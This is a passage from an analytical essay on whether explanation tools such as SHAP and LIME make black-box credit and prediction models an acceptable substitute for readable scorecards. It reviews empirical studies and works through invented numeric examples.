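A team can train a complex model to measure the accuracy gap instead of assuming it, even if it never deploys that model. Semenova and colleagues recommend running several standard algorithms first, since that is easier than searching for an optimal interpretable model. If the algorithms all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and the search is likely to succeed. INSEAD Knowledge instead suggests starting with a white box and using it as the benchmark that a black box has to beat.

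If the gap is worth closing, an explanation tool can help find out what the simple model lacks. Here is an invented credit example with four groups of equal size:

| Group | Actual default rate | Best formula with separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation, no missed payments | 10% | 6% |
| High utilisation, no missed payments | 14% | 18% |
| Low utilisation, missed payments | 20% | 24% |
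| High utilisation, missed payments | 40% | 36% |

The formula adds one fixed amount for high utilisation and another for missed payments, so its predictions are 4 points off for each of the four groups. Boosted trees would get all four right. A plot of their predictions would show that high utilisation adds 4 points to the risk of someone with no missed payments and 20 points to the risk of someone with some. The developer can then add a term worth 16 points for people with both problems. With a base of 10 points, 4 more for high utilisation and 10 more for missed payments, the formula now matches the actual rates exactly, so the lender no longer needs the trees.

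Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, took a similar approach to short-term loans in the UK. They began with a "fast and frugal tree", in which every question can lead straight to a decision. For example, a lender might refuse anyone who has been in their job for five years or less, then refuse anyone who has ever defaulted, and approve the rest. They trained a group of neural networks on the variables in the tree and plotted how the networks' predictions changed with each variable and each pair of variables. A person then used the plots to decide whether to reorder the questions or add branches, at most one per question.

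They report that this significantly improved the tree's accuracy while keeping it explainable. But the networks used only the variables that the original tree had selected, so they could reveal a missing interaction between those variables but not a useful variable that the tree had left out. Schwartz and colleagues avoided this limitation by applying SHAP to a model that used all the characteristics before choosing some for their EBM. In IBM's semiconductor project, one published example, using a complex model improved a small tree by about 13 percent.

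Faithfulness matters less when developers use explanations to find terms to add to a model. If a plot wrongly suggests an interaction, the developer adds the term, finds that accuracy on new data doesn't improve, and removes it, losing some time. Nobody runs that check when a lender sends the same kind of explanation to a declined applicant.

Developers may also need to shorten a model that has become too long to read as they added terms. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) starts with a loan-default equation that multiplies 42 characteristics together, each raised to its own power, and reduces it to a rule with seven characteristics that records only whether a high value of each means more or less risk. Another version converts the powers to points, so powers of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4 for utilisation, time in employment and age would become 5, 3 and 1 points.

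In tests on four financial datasets, dropping the weaker characteristics barely reduced predictive performance. With further simplification, the rules could stop reproducing the original equation's ranking of applicants well before they stopped classifying effectively. One would expect this when the Rashomon set is large, because very different models can then predict about equally well. However, the original equation was already interpretable, so the results don't show how much less accurate the short rules are than a black box.

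A team that trains a complex model to measure how much accuracy its scorecard gives up also ends up with a complex model that is ready to use. If that model scores half a point higher and its SHAP charts are ready, the team may stop working on the scorecard, as Rudin and colleagues fear.

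## Whether an explained black box can replace a readable model

A team that stops work on its scorecard is relying on SHAP charts to make up for not being able to read its model. Such a chart can be incomplete even when its arithmetic is exact, as a small invented example shows.

### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose a lender has two models that use only debt and length of credit history. Model A adds 20 points of default risk when an applicant has both high debt and a short history, but nothing for either one alone. Model B adds 10 points for each.

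| Applicant | Risk under model A | Risk under model B |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt, long history | 10% | 10% |
| High debt, long history | 10% | 20% |
| Low debt, short history | 10% | 20% |
| High debt, short history | 30% | 30% |

To explain the 30 percent in the last row, SHAP compares that applicant with a baseline, here the applicant in the first row, who has neither trait. SHAP adds the traits one at a time and records how much the risk rises at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages over both orders:

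$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac12\big[f(\text{debt only})-f(\text{neither})\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(\text{both})-f(\text{history only})\big]$$

For model A this is half of 0 plus half of 20, or 10 points. For model B it is half of 10 plus half of 10, also 10 points. The same calculation gives the short history 10 points in both models, so an applicant with both traits gets the same chart from either.

Suppose the lender declines anyone with a predicted risk above 15 percent, and this applicant pays off the debt. With Model A, the predicted risk falls to 10 percent and the lender approves the loan, but with Model B it falls only to 20 percent and the lender declines the applicant again, a difference nobody could have predicted from the chart.

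The chart is correct, but it divides up only one applicant's risk, and the two models disagree only about other applicants. A chart for an applicant with only high debt would reveal the difference, because model A gives that debt 0 points and model B gives it 10. Some versions of SHAP report interactions separately, which would also distinguish the models. Both methods are easy with two traits but much harder with dozens.

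The baseline matters here, as it did in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation. If the lender compares the applicant with someone with low debt and a short history, model A's chart assigns all 20 points to debt. If the lender instead uses someone with high debt and a long history, the chart assigns all 20 points to the short history. The lender can therefore blame the debt, the history or both equally, and each chart will be arithmetically correct.

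### Errors from sampling and simplifying

An exact Shapley calculation can require the model's output for every combination of characteristics, and the 23 characteristics in the FICO contest have about 8.4 million combinations. For many models other than trees, the software therefore samples some of the orders in which characteristics can be added and averages the results.

In model A, a random order gives debt either 0 or 20 points, with equal chance. An estimate from four sampled orders could easily be 5 points, and the next could be 15. With 100 orders, the typical error falls to 1 point. Model B has no sampling error, because every order gives debt 10 points. The error in model A comes from the interaction between the two traits, and interactions are often the reason for choosing a complex model.

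LIME's explanation also depends on how quickly the user chooses to reduce an altered record's weight as it becomes less like the applicant's. If LIME fits its linear formula to all four rows of model A with equal weight, the formula attributes 10 points to each trait. If LIME instead gives almost no weight to the applicant with neither trait, who is the least similar, the formula attributes 20 points to each trait and implies a default risk of minus 10 percent for that applicant. Drawing more altered records would make each answer more stable from run to run, but it wouldn't settle which weighting to use.

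### Who picks the explanation

A lender that can choose among explanation methods and their settings can also choose which explanation an applicant sees. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this makes the tools unsuitable when the giver and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. A bank that has refused a loan benefits from a reason the applicant can't contest. A developer debugging a model has no such incentive, and Bordt and colleagues accept that the tools are useful for debugging and scientific exploration.

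To show how much choice a provider has over explanations, Bordt and colleagues trained boosted trees on an income dataset and used four methods to explain the prediction for one person. SHAP attributed a large contribution to the first of 12 characteristics, while a method based on counterfactuals put the most weight on the ninth. These methods measure different things, so the disagreement doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. Bordt and colleagues think this is the difficulty, because a reviewer can reject a method whose results don't depend on the model at all, but has no correct answer to check against when choosing between two reasonable methods.

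Counterfactual explanations give the provider just as much freedom to choose which explanation to give. On a German credit dataset with 20 characteristics, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant.

The provider also chooses the model, which can change the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but their SHAP charts could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for boosted trees also worked for logistic regression. This is weaker evidence against the tools, because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, and faithful explanations should then differ. A bank choosing among equally accurate readable scorecards could also pick the one whose reasons it liked best. Bordt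 and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this.

In one of their examples, they trained a classifier to recognise breast cancer with 96 percent accuracy, then trained the same kind of classifier on randomly assigned labels. The SHAP charts for the two were hard to tell apart. A test on new patients would have exposed the useless classifier at once, so developers can't rely on a sensible-looking chart in place of ordinary testing either.

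A dishonest provider can manipulate the explanations. Many explanation tools query the model about artificial records that don't resemble any real person's. The provider can change how the model responds to these records without changing its decisions about real applicants. An auditor who reads the code might catch this, but would find it much harder to object to a provider that tried several reasonable settings and kept the most convenient result.

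Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the bank's explanations. The examiner has to be able to run the model to check whether the explanations match it, and an examiner who can run the model can test it directly for discrimination. They call the explanations useless at that point. Their argument is persuasive for explanations that the bank supplies, but the examiner could also run an explanation tool and choose the settings. Bordt and colleagues allow that an examiner's own tests might resemble some explanation methods. Their objection therefore applies mainly to letting the bank choose how the model is explained, which the regulator in Blattner and colleagues' game avoids by specifying the summary itself. A declined applicant usually cannot make that choice.

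### What people think they understand

A readable model is of little use to people who can't follow it, so researchers have tested how well people understand readable models and black boxes. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (*Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, 2022) asked medical students to rate explanations on a seven-point scale. In a test using models that predicted heart disease from 13 characteristics, 100 students gave a median rating of 6 to a decision tree, 4 to a linear regression and 2 to a neural network with no explanation. In a test using models that detected tumours in brain scans, another 101 students gave the tree 4 and the network 2.

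A third group of 98 students rated the brain scan network with various explanations. The median rating rose to 6 both for a picture highlighting the areas that had mattered to the prediction and for similar scans shown with the network's predictions for them. It was only 3 for a picture of the patterns the network generally responded to.

The explained network thus got a higher rating than the decision tree on the same kind of scan, although different students rated the two. It also got 89 percent of scans right, compared with 58 percent for the tree, so a hospital would have little reason to want the tree. But the ratings measure how plausible the explanations seem, not how faithful they are to the model. A medical student may well like a picture that marks the tumour even if the network relied on something else.

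John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, compared people's impressions with what they could work out. He asked 400 adults in France to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros. A quarter got no explanation, and another quarter saw the points system of a readable model with six characteristics. The rest saw either a Shapley explanation or counterfactuals for a neural network about as accurate as the readable model. Everyone then answered two questions of each type below, with each type scored from 0 to 2.

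| What the questions tested | No explanation | Points system | Shapley | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a fact counted for or against the applicant | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| How to change the loan request to improve the chances | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| How other changes to the applicant's record would affect the chances | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The Shapley explanation did best on the first type of question, which it answers directly. On the other two types, people who saw it did about as well as they would have with no explanation. This fits the example of models A and B, where the chart accounts for the present decision but doesn't show what would happen if the applicant's record changed. Yet people who saw the Shapley explanation felt more able to change their request successfully than those who saw no explanation, with average ratings of 4.46 and 3.97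 out of 7.

Counterfactuals helped people change their requests, but people who saw them did worse on the last type of question than those who saw no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that the people shown counterfactuals had focused on the two things these mentioned, the loan's amount and length.

Some of the correct answers were surprising, such as that asking to borrow more improved the chances of approval. Common sense therefore misled people, which probably explains the very low score of 0.49 and made the points system especially useful. John-Mathews calls the results preliminary, and a real points system could hardly be easier to read than this one, which had six characteristics.

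### A study that favoured the black box

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, found no such advantage for readable models. They ran two studies in the United States, one with 168 education workers and one with 168 real estate workers. The education models predicted whether a student would fail, and the housing models predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000.

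Each participant saw one black box (a random forest, with or without SHAP charts) and one readable model (a decision tree or a linear regression). For each model, they guessed its output for one student or house and then named the characteristic that most affected its outputs overall.

Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between black boxes and readable models as groups on either task, but there were differences between particular types. In the education study, 87 of the 91 people who saw SHAP charts and 72 of the 77 who saw a linear formula named the right characteristic, compared with only 65 of the 83 who saw a tree. Bell and colleagues think people who saw a tree tended to pick whatever was at the top or at the end of a branch. Participants in both studies also found the readable models significantly more confusing, although Bell and colleagues write in their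 discussion that none of their four measures showed a difference.

These results are a good reason not to assume that people will understand a tree diagram without further explanation. They are weaker evidence that a black box can do the same job. Everyone saw how important each characteristic was to the model overall, which is the answer to the second question. Teachers can often get the first question right without knowing how the model works, by guessing that it will flag a student with poor grades. Neither task tested whether people could tell what the model would do if one fact about the student changed, the kind of question on which the points system did so well in France. With only one guess per person, the study could also have missed a real difference.

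Bell and colleagues also suggest that black boxes may be both the most accurate and the most explainable models. In their housing data, XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, had the clearest advantage in accuracy. Of the quarter of houses it ranked highest, 85 percent sold above the threshold. But the participants never saw XGBoost, and the random forest they saw scored 78 percent on this measure, the same as the decision tree.

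### Whether reading a model helps people catch its errors

Even people who understand a model may not notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw its coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight characteristics of each apartment, but every participant saw all eight.

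In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the coefficients of the two-characteristic model were the best at guessing its predictions. They didn't follow its advice any more closely than people who saw the eight-characteristic model as a black box, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for how unusual this combination was, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the model's coefficients corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median gave the same result.

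Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who saw the coefficients corrected mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the difference between the groups almost disappeared when participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual.

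This counts against the idea that showing users how a model works helps them catch its errors. It isn't evidence for explanation tools, because nobody in the experiments used one. The "black box" was the same readable model with its coefficients hidden. Participants also judged one apartment at a time. A developer who reads "$350,000 per bathroom" before anyone uses the model has time to ask how that coefficient would affect the predicted price of a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Rudin's strongest examples, such as the faulty data in the New York electrical grid project, come from this earlier stage.

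There is a comparable experiment on explanation tools, with professionals doing their own job. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, worked with three fraud analysts who reviewed real online purchases. A random forest had scored these purchases as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. The analysts reviewed 500 purchases under each condition:

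| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost to wrong decisions | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 51 |
| Score with SHAP | 9.7% | 67 |
| Score with LIME | 11.6% | 58 |
| Score with randomly chosen characteristics as the "explanation" | 9.0% | 56 |

The first column compares the analysts with someone who decided every case correctly. The score made them faster, but none of the three explanation tools (SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter) significantly reduced the losses, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed them down. The analysts still felt better informed, and said they were sure of 36 percent of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24 percent with only the score.

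These results reversed those of an earlier experiment on the same task, in which Jesus and colleagues found that the model score made analysts less accurate and that explanations recovered much of the loss. But half of the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15 percent in the real review queue. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real rate, accounted for the money at stake and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Their experiment is closer to the real job, though it still had only three participants. It also didn't include a readable model, so it can't show whether the analysts would have done better with one.

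### Which jobs a tool can take over

An explanation tool can give a developer a first check on a black box, as LIME did with the newsgroup model. A normal-looking chart is much weaker evidence than one that shows a fault. Even the breast cancer classifier trained on random labels produced a normal-looking chart, and the developer may have explained only cases where the fault doesn't appear.

A tool can also give a true reason for a single decision. The lender could commit to a method, settings and baseline before it sees any applications, to limit its freedom to pick a flattering explanation. If the purpose is to tell people what to change, the lender should also use a counterfactual, because the Shapley explanation barely helped with that in the French experiment.

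In research, an explanation can suggest what to study next. Oh and Jin argue that a pattern in a reliable model becomes a serious hypothesis only when other theory or evidence supports it or someone can test it.

No set of individual explanations can guarantee how a black box will treat cases that nobody has examined. Suppose the lender has to ensure that a longer credit history never raises predicted risk, as FICO wanted in its contest. In a scorecard with 23 yes-or-no characteristics, a reviewer can check the points for a long credit history. If they don't raise the risk, the rule holds for all 8.4 million possible combinations of characteristics, including those the lender has never seen.

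With a black box, the lender could take 10,000 random applicants with short histories, change each record to a long history and run the model again. This tests the rule more directly than SHAP charts do. If the predicted risk never rises, the lender can be about 95 percent confident that a longer history would raise it for fewer than 0.03 percent of such applicants. That could still be nearly 300 people in a million, and the estimate holds only while new applicants resemble those tested.

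The lender doesn't necessarily need a readable model to get this guarantee. Software for boosted trees can force the predicted risk to move in only one direction as a characteristic changes, even if nobody can follow the finished model. Bordt and colleagues likewise say that a society unwilling to give the owners of black boxes any discretion would have to forbid such models and use readable or "otherwise constrained" ones. But a developer has to think of each constraint in advance, whereas someone who reads a scorecard may notice a problem that nobody thought to rule out.

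## What people choose and do when explanations are available

A lender could accept that faults are easier to notice in a scorecard and still choose boosted trees with SHAP charts. Researchers could test whether lenders do this, and whether the charts are the reason, by randomly giving an explanation tool to some developers but not others and recording which models each group picks. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Existing studies address parts of this question: which system people prefer when they can't have both accuracy and transparency, whether people want explanations when they can get predictions without them, and what data scientists do with the tools.

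### Accuracy against transparency

Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people to choose an AI system as if they were its deployer. The participants, most of them in the United Kingdom, came from an online recruitment platform. Each had three systems to choose from:

| System | Accuracy | Transparency |
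|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | Full |
| B | 85% | Partial |
| C | 95% | None |

The system had one of four uses: predicting an eye disease from scans, screening job applicants, predicting whether borrowers would repay, or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. The instructions said that all three systems were already in use for similar purposes, so participants had no reason to worry that 75 percent was too low to be workable.

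About a third of the participants chose each system. With A, B and C scored as 1, 2 and 3, the average choice was 1.99, so A and C must have had nearly equal shares, and the standard deviation of 0.82 implies that together they had about 67 percent. About two-thirds of participants therefore gave up at least 10 points of accuracy for some transparency, including about a third who gave up 20. A lender would give up far less on the FICO data, where less than 1 point separated the four best models.

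People were more willing to do without transparency in medicine. Hunsicker and colleagues' regression implies that about 43 percent chose the black box for the eye disease, compared with about 29 percent for loans and hiring and 31 percent for criminal justice. They write that a preference for accuracy was about 1.88 times as probable in medicine as in credit scoring, but 1.88 is an odds ratio, and the implied probability was only about 1.5 times as high. The area of use, the wording and the instructions about responsibility together explained roughly 4 percent of the variation in people's choices.

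Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may not expect to understand a medical explanation even when a doctor gives it, so they see little point in giving up accuracy for one. They also cite Nussberger and colleagues (2022), who found that the public prioritizes accuracy over interpretability when the stakes are high. But all four uses in the 2025 experiment were high-stakes, so high stakes alone can't explain why people treated an eye scan differently from a loan. Nussberger and colleagues also studied attitudes to a trade-off between the two qualities, which is quite different from a deployer's decision about a tool that is supposed to provide both.

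None of the three systems was an explained black box. System B was partly transparent but less accurate than C, while an explained version of C would have kept the 95 percent accuracy and added an account of each decision. Without that option, the experiment gives only a rough upper limit on how much an explanation tool could change people's choices. A third of participants chose C without any explanation. A tool could have moved some of the other two thirds to C, if they had believed that it made C transparent enough.

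When Hunsicker and colleagues registered their study, they predicted that people who had to defend their choice would favour a transparent system. The results hinted at the opposite. Participants who read that they alone were responsible for the choice and would have to justify it had 1.45 times the odds of preferring accuracy. Hunsicker and colleagues declined to interpret this effect because it depended on whether the analysis included people who had failed an attention check. It would not be very surprising if the effect were real, because these participants expected to justify one choice of system, and "95 percent accurate" is an easy defence of that choice. Average accuracy would not help a loan officer, who has to justify individual refusals.

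Some participants read each system's accuracy rate and others read its error rate, so system C was described as either right 95 percent of the time or wrong 5 percent of the time. People who read accuracy rates trusted their chosen system more, but the two groups did not clearly differ in which system they chose. Many studies of explanation tools measure trust, and this result is a reason not to assume that people who trust a system more would choose differently.

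The participants spent about seven minutes on the study and had nothing to lose from a bad choice. Their preferences may also differ from those of professional developers. Participants who said they enjoyed exploring technical systems were more likely to choose transparency, and developers presumably enjoy this more than most people do. But Hunsicker and colleagues asked about enjoyment only after participants had chosen, so the choice may have influenced the answers.

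### Cost experts at a carmaker

Hammann and Wouters (2025), in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, studied professionals who estimated the costs of products in development for a German car manufacturer. In a task that mirrored this work, the professionals compared three kinds of model. Gradient boosting, the method behind the lender's trees, was the most accurate and the hardest to explain. The others were linear regression and case-based reasoning, which estimates a new product's cost from similar past products.

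The experts mostly chose one of the simpler models, although these were less accurate than gradient boosting, which they preferred in only a few situations. This is better evidence about deployers than a seven-minute online choice, because the experts knew what an estimate was for and who would question it.

Hammann and Wouters think the experts wanted to interact with the model. A cost expert has to compare the estimate with their own guess, change an assumption to see what happens, and explain to engineers and managers why a part looks expensive. Interaction matters more when the expert has much less information than the task needs. Accordingly, explainability carried more weight when the project was unpredictable, the estimate was for a complete product, the cost was far from its target, or development was at an early stage. Hammann and Wouters also tested whether the company having made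 a predecessor of the product mattered, but they don't list this among the factors that did.

These results show what kind of model the experts wanted, but not whether an explanation tool would have changed that preference. The comparison was between kinds of model, with gradient boosting as the less explainable one, not between gradient boosting with and without SHAP. The experts' reasons suggest that a Shapley chart might not have been enough. They wanted to know how the estimate would respond to a different assumption, and Shapley explanations barely helped with such questions in the French loan experiment. Software that let the experts change an input and rerun the trees would have come closer to what they wanted, even though nobody could read the model.

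These preferences are also hard to measure. Hammann and Wouters measured the importance of explainability directly and indirectly and got different results. They conclude that researchers should use the indirect measure only with caution.

### Taking the prediction and leaving the explanation

In these studies, people who chose a transparent system automatically got its transparency. An explanation tool makes transparency optional, because a user can take the prediction without opening the explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), the economist Alex Chan tested whether people want both the prediction and the explanation.

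Chan's participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender, and their decisions could affect real loans of $10,000. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, each participant considered two unemployed borrowers, one classed by an AI as low risk and the other as high risk. Following the AI maximised the lender's expected profit, but participants could override it by treating the two borrowers equally. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of Chan's paper, some participants got a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others got a dollar if the loan was repaid.

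Chan publicly registered his design in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025) and planned for 2,500 participants. Some could choose whether to see an explanation, while others would always or never see one. The most detailed explanation used SHAP to show how much the borrower's finances, race and gender had contributed to the rating.

About 80 percent of participants asked for the risk scores, but only about 45 percent asked for the explanations. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than the others to see the predictions and less eager to see the explanations. Altiorem reports that they avoided explanations more often by 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5 percent, which implies that about 54 percent of them avoided explanations, compared with about 45 percent of the others. The Harvard account reports a difference of about 10 points for a condition that drew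 attention to fairness.

The participants seem to have been avoiding the discovery that a profitable recommendation rested on race or gender. A dislike of extra reading doesn't explain the result, because the two pay groups avoided explanations at almost the same rate in another version of the experiment, where Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. Chan has since described the finding more cautiously. His November 2025 abstract, which the blog post *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) reproduces, says that the avoidance "disappeared" when demographics were hidden or the explanation was described as purely financial, while his 2026 abstract says that it "faded".

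The explanations did affect the decisions of people who saw them. According to Altiorem, participants who learned that race and gender had raised the predicted risk were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the borrowers equally. This was a 40.6 percent increase, which implies that the share rose from about 18 percent to about 26 percent, so most people who saw the explanation still didn't choose equal treatment.

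Chan's participants never chose between models, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations lead anyone to adopt a black box. It does show how a lender could buy one because an explanation tool is available, then get little from the tool. The compliance department might approve boosted trees because they can be explained, while the loan officers, whose bonuses depend on repayment, look at the scores without opening the explanations. This makes the critics' fear that tools serve as an excuse more plausible, because a tool can help get a model approved even if no one uses it.

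A scorecard makes this harder, since the points that produce the score are also the explanation. If the card gave points for race, they would be printed on it. But many lenders would have software add up the points and show the officer only the total, and an officer who didn't want to know could avoid looking at the card just as easily. The problem Chan found therefore applies to any model whose users don't have to look inside it.

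Participants in Chan's study also penalized people more for avoiding explanations. They could pay a small amount to reduce another person's bonus. According to Altiorem, they took away 13.3 percent of the earnings of people with the repayment bonus who had accepted a biased recommendation, and the penalty was 51 percent higher for those who had chosen not to learn how the AI reached that recommendation. A lender that owns an explanation tool and ignores it might look worse to the public than one that never had a tool.

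### Explanations that people undervalue

In a second experiment, Chan removed the conflict over fairness and asked what people would pay for an explanation that could help them predict repayment. The AI had labelled a borrower high risk, and the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants first said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was a reason for the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate, and again said how much they would pay for the explanation.

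The new fact should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of such labels are due to the gap and half to missed payments:

| What the participant knows about the gap | Chance of repayment if the gap caused the label | Chance of repayment if missed payments caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 30% |
| The borrower was studying | 80% | 30% |

A participant who doesn't know about the gap should predict default regardless of the explanation. That prediction is right 65 percent of the time, and the explanation can't improve it. Once the participant knows about the certificate, the average chance of repayment is 55 percent, so the best prediction without an explanation is repayment, which is right 55 percent of the time. With the explanation, the participant can predict repayment when the gap caused the label and default when missed payments did,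 which raises accuracy by 20 points to 75 percent.

Chan's participants offered 25.6 percent less after learning about the certificate. Offers rose, by 23.7 percent, only among people whom Chan had first taken through the reasoning. Perhaps the others felt they knew enough about the gap without another fact about it.

This mistake would push a deployer away from complex models. Unlike the lender in the made-up calculation, which expected too much of SHAP, a lender that made the same mistake as Chan's participants would expect too little, at least where its staff know things about applicants that the model doesn't. It might then keep a scorecard when explained trees would have served it better. Chan also planned to give some participants a model with two variables and others a model with four, but because he assigned the models, this part of the design doesn't show which one people would have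 picked.

### Data scientists with a tool in hand

Developers usually encounter explanation tools earlier than loan officers do, while deciding whether a model is ready. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed eleven data scientists at this stage. Each received a dataset, a finished model and a tool for examining it. Six had an additive model from InterpretML, and five had boosted trees with SHAP. Both models predicted, with about 90 percent accuracy, whether someone in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000.

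Kaur and colleagues had interviewed six other data scientists about problems they often met in their work, and they planted several of these in the data. Most of the eleven missed most of the planted faults:

| Fault in the data | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| For 10 percent of high earners, the average age, 38, replaced the real age | 4 of 11 |
| Federal employment appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
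| Education appeared twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |

The false ages made the predictions jump at exactly 38. This jump should be visible in a chart of the model, but seven participants did not identify its cause. Participants did better on a question that depended less on charts. Ten of the eleven saw a problem with using a model trained on 1994 data today.

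Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, even though they had standard tutorials. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious about it. They also leaned towards deploying it when shown manipulated explanations that made no sense, although more experienced participants did so less.

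The leaning towards deployment is the result closest to the critics' account, in which developers stop looking for a better model once they have a plausible chart. If people favour deployment even when the charts are nonsensical, the presence of an explanation may matter more than its content. But the data scientists may have been inclined to deploy whatever model they had. All eleven people in the observed group had a tool, and comparing sensible charts with nonsensical ones can't show what people would have decided without charts. Participants also judged one model at a time. A developer who is too willing to deploy boosted trees with SHAP may be just as willing to deploy an additive model, and Kaur and colleagues saw misplaced trust with both tools.

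In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added the missing comparison group, people with no built-in explanations. They randomly assigned 119 machine learning practitioners to five conditions. The control group used an ordinary programming setup. Two groups had fixed charts, either of an additive model or of a black box explained by SHAP. The other two had interactive software, built on either an interpretable model or a black box. Everyone explored the data and answered the same questions about the data and the model.

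Practitioners with fixed charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17 percent less accurate. Kaur and colleagues had hoped interactive software would make people think harder. People had to put in more mental effort with it and found it less usable, but they still settled for inaccurate answers.

Kaur and colleagues think people stop at the first answer that seems good enough. They illustrate this with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Suppose it predicts that a 37-year-old who paid $52.55 for a first-class ticket survived, and a practitioner wants to know what change would reverse the prediction. Cutting the fare to $10 would reverse it. Raising the age to 70 would not, for someone in first class, though it sounds right because older passengers were less likely to survive. A chart showing that age matters makes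 this wrong answer easy to accept, while a person without the chart might have had to test it on the model.

Experience with machine learning didn't prevent the problem. In the 2024 study, more accurate answers were associated with lower confidence, more scepticism and lower usability ratings for the software. The finding was exploratory, but it should worry toolmakers, who try to make people confident and software pleasant to use.

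The experiment is good evidence that a tool can leave a developer understanding less than before. In the made-up calculation, even the disappointing tool slightly reduced the actual harm from opacity. If a tool makes developers check less, that harm could rise above its original 5 units, and the switch to boosted trees would lose more than 2. But the practitioners who had charts of a readable model were also quick and inaccurate, so the result counts against relying on charts of any kind and gives no particular reason to prefer an additive model to an explained black box. Kaur and colleagues also assigned each practitioner a model, so the experiment doesn't show which one they would have chosen.

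### The missing experiment

Each existing study lacks something needed to show how explanations affect the choice between interpretable and complex models. Hunsicker and colleagues recorded a choice between systems, but none of the options was a black box with explanations. Chan and the later Kaur study randomly varied access to explanations but kept the model fixed. Hammann and Wouters, whose paper is one of the few to observe such choices, write that empirical studies of how people weigh explainability against accuracy are lacking.

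To fill the gap, researchers could recruit people who build or approve models at work and give them a credit dataset. Each participant would train a scorecard, an explainable boosting machine and boosted trees, then recommend one for use. The researchers would randomly assign participants to three groups. The first would have no explanation tool, the second would have SHAP from the start, and the third would get SHAP only after committing to a model, without knowing about it in advance.

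Comparing the participants' recommendations would show whether having SHAP affects which model people choose, since those who had it from the start would differ from the rest only in having it when they chose. To find out whether SHAP improved the choice, the researchers could test the recommended models on later data, comparing people who had SHAP throughout with people who got it after committing to a model. Both groups could use SHAP to repair their final model, so a difference in results would come mainly from having had it during the choice.

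The overall effect could hide movement in both directions. Here are some invented shares of developers:

| Developer | Picks without SHAP | Picks with SHAP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the trees in any case | Trees | Trees | 30% |
| Wants a readable model in any case | Readable | Readable | 45% |
| Accepts the trees once they have explanations | Readable | Trees | 18% |
| Finds a fault in the trees, or uses SHAP to build something simpler | Trees | Readable | 7% |

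Without the tool, 37 percent of these developers pick the trees, and with it 48 percent do. The difference is 11 points because 18 percent switch to the trees and 7 percent switch away. If both shares were 18 percent, the experiment would show no effect, even though the tool had changed more than a third of the choices. Asking people for a provisional choice before they see SHAP would reveal some of this switching, but it might also make them reluctant to change their minds.

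Researchers would need about 320 professionals in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 11 percentage points. If Kaur and colleagues had split their 119 practitioners into two groups for this comparison, they could have reliably detected only a difference of about 25 points or more.

The accuracy gap should also vary, with the trees predicting no better than the readable models on some datasets and several points better on others. If SHAP led more people to choose the trees even where they had no advantage, the critics would be right that the tools lead people to use unnecessary black boxes. Defenders would expect SHAP to change choices mostly where the trees were much more accurate, and would expect better results on the later data in those cases. Another group could receive fake explanations that listed randomly chosen characteristics, as the fraud analysts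 did. If these led as many people to choose the trees as SHAP did, the content of the explanations could hardly be the reason.

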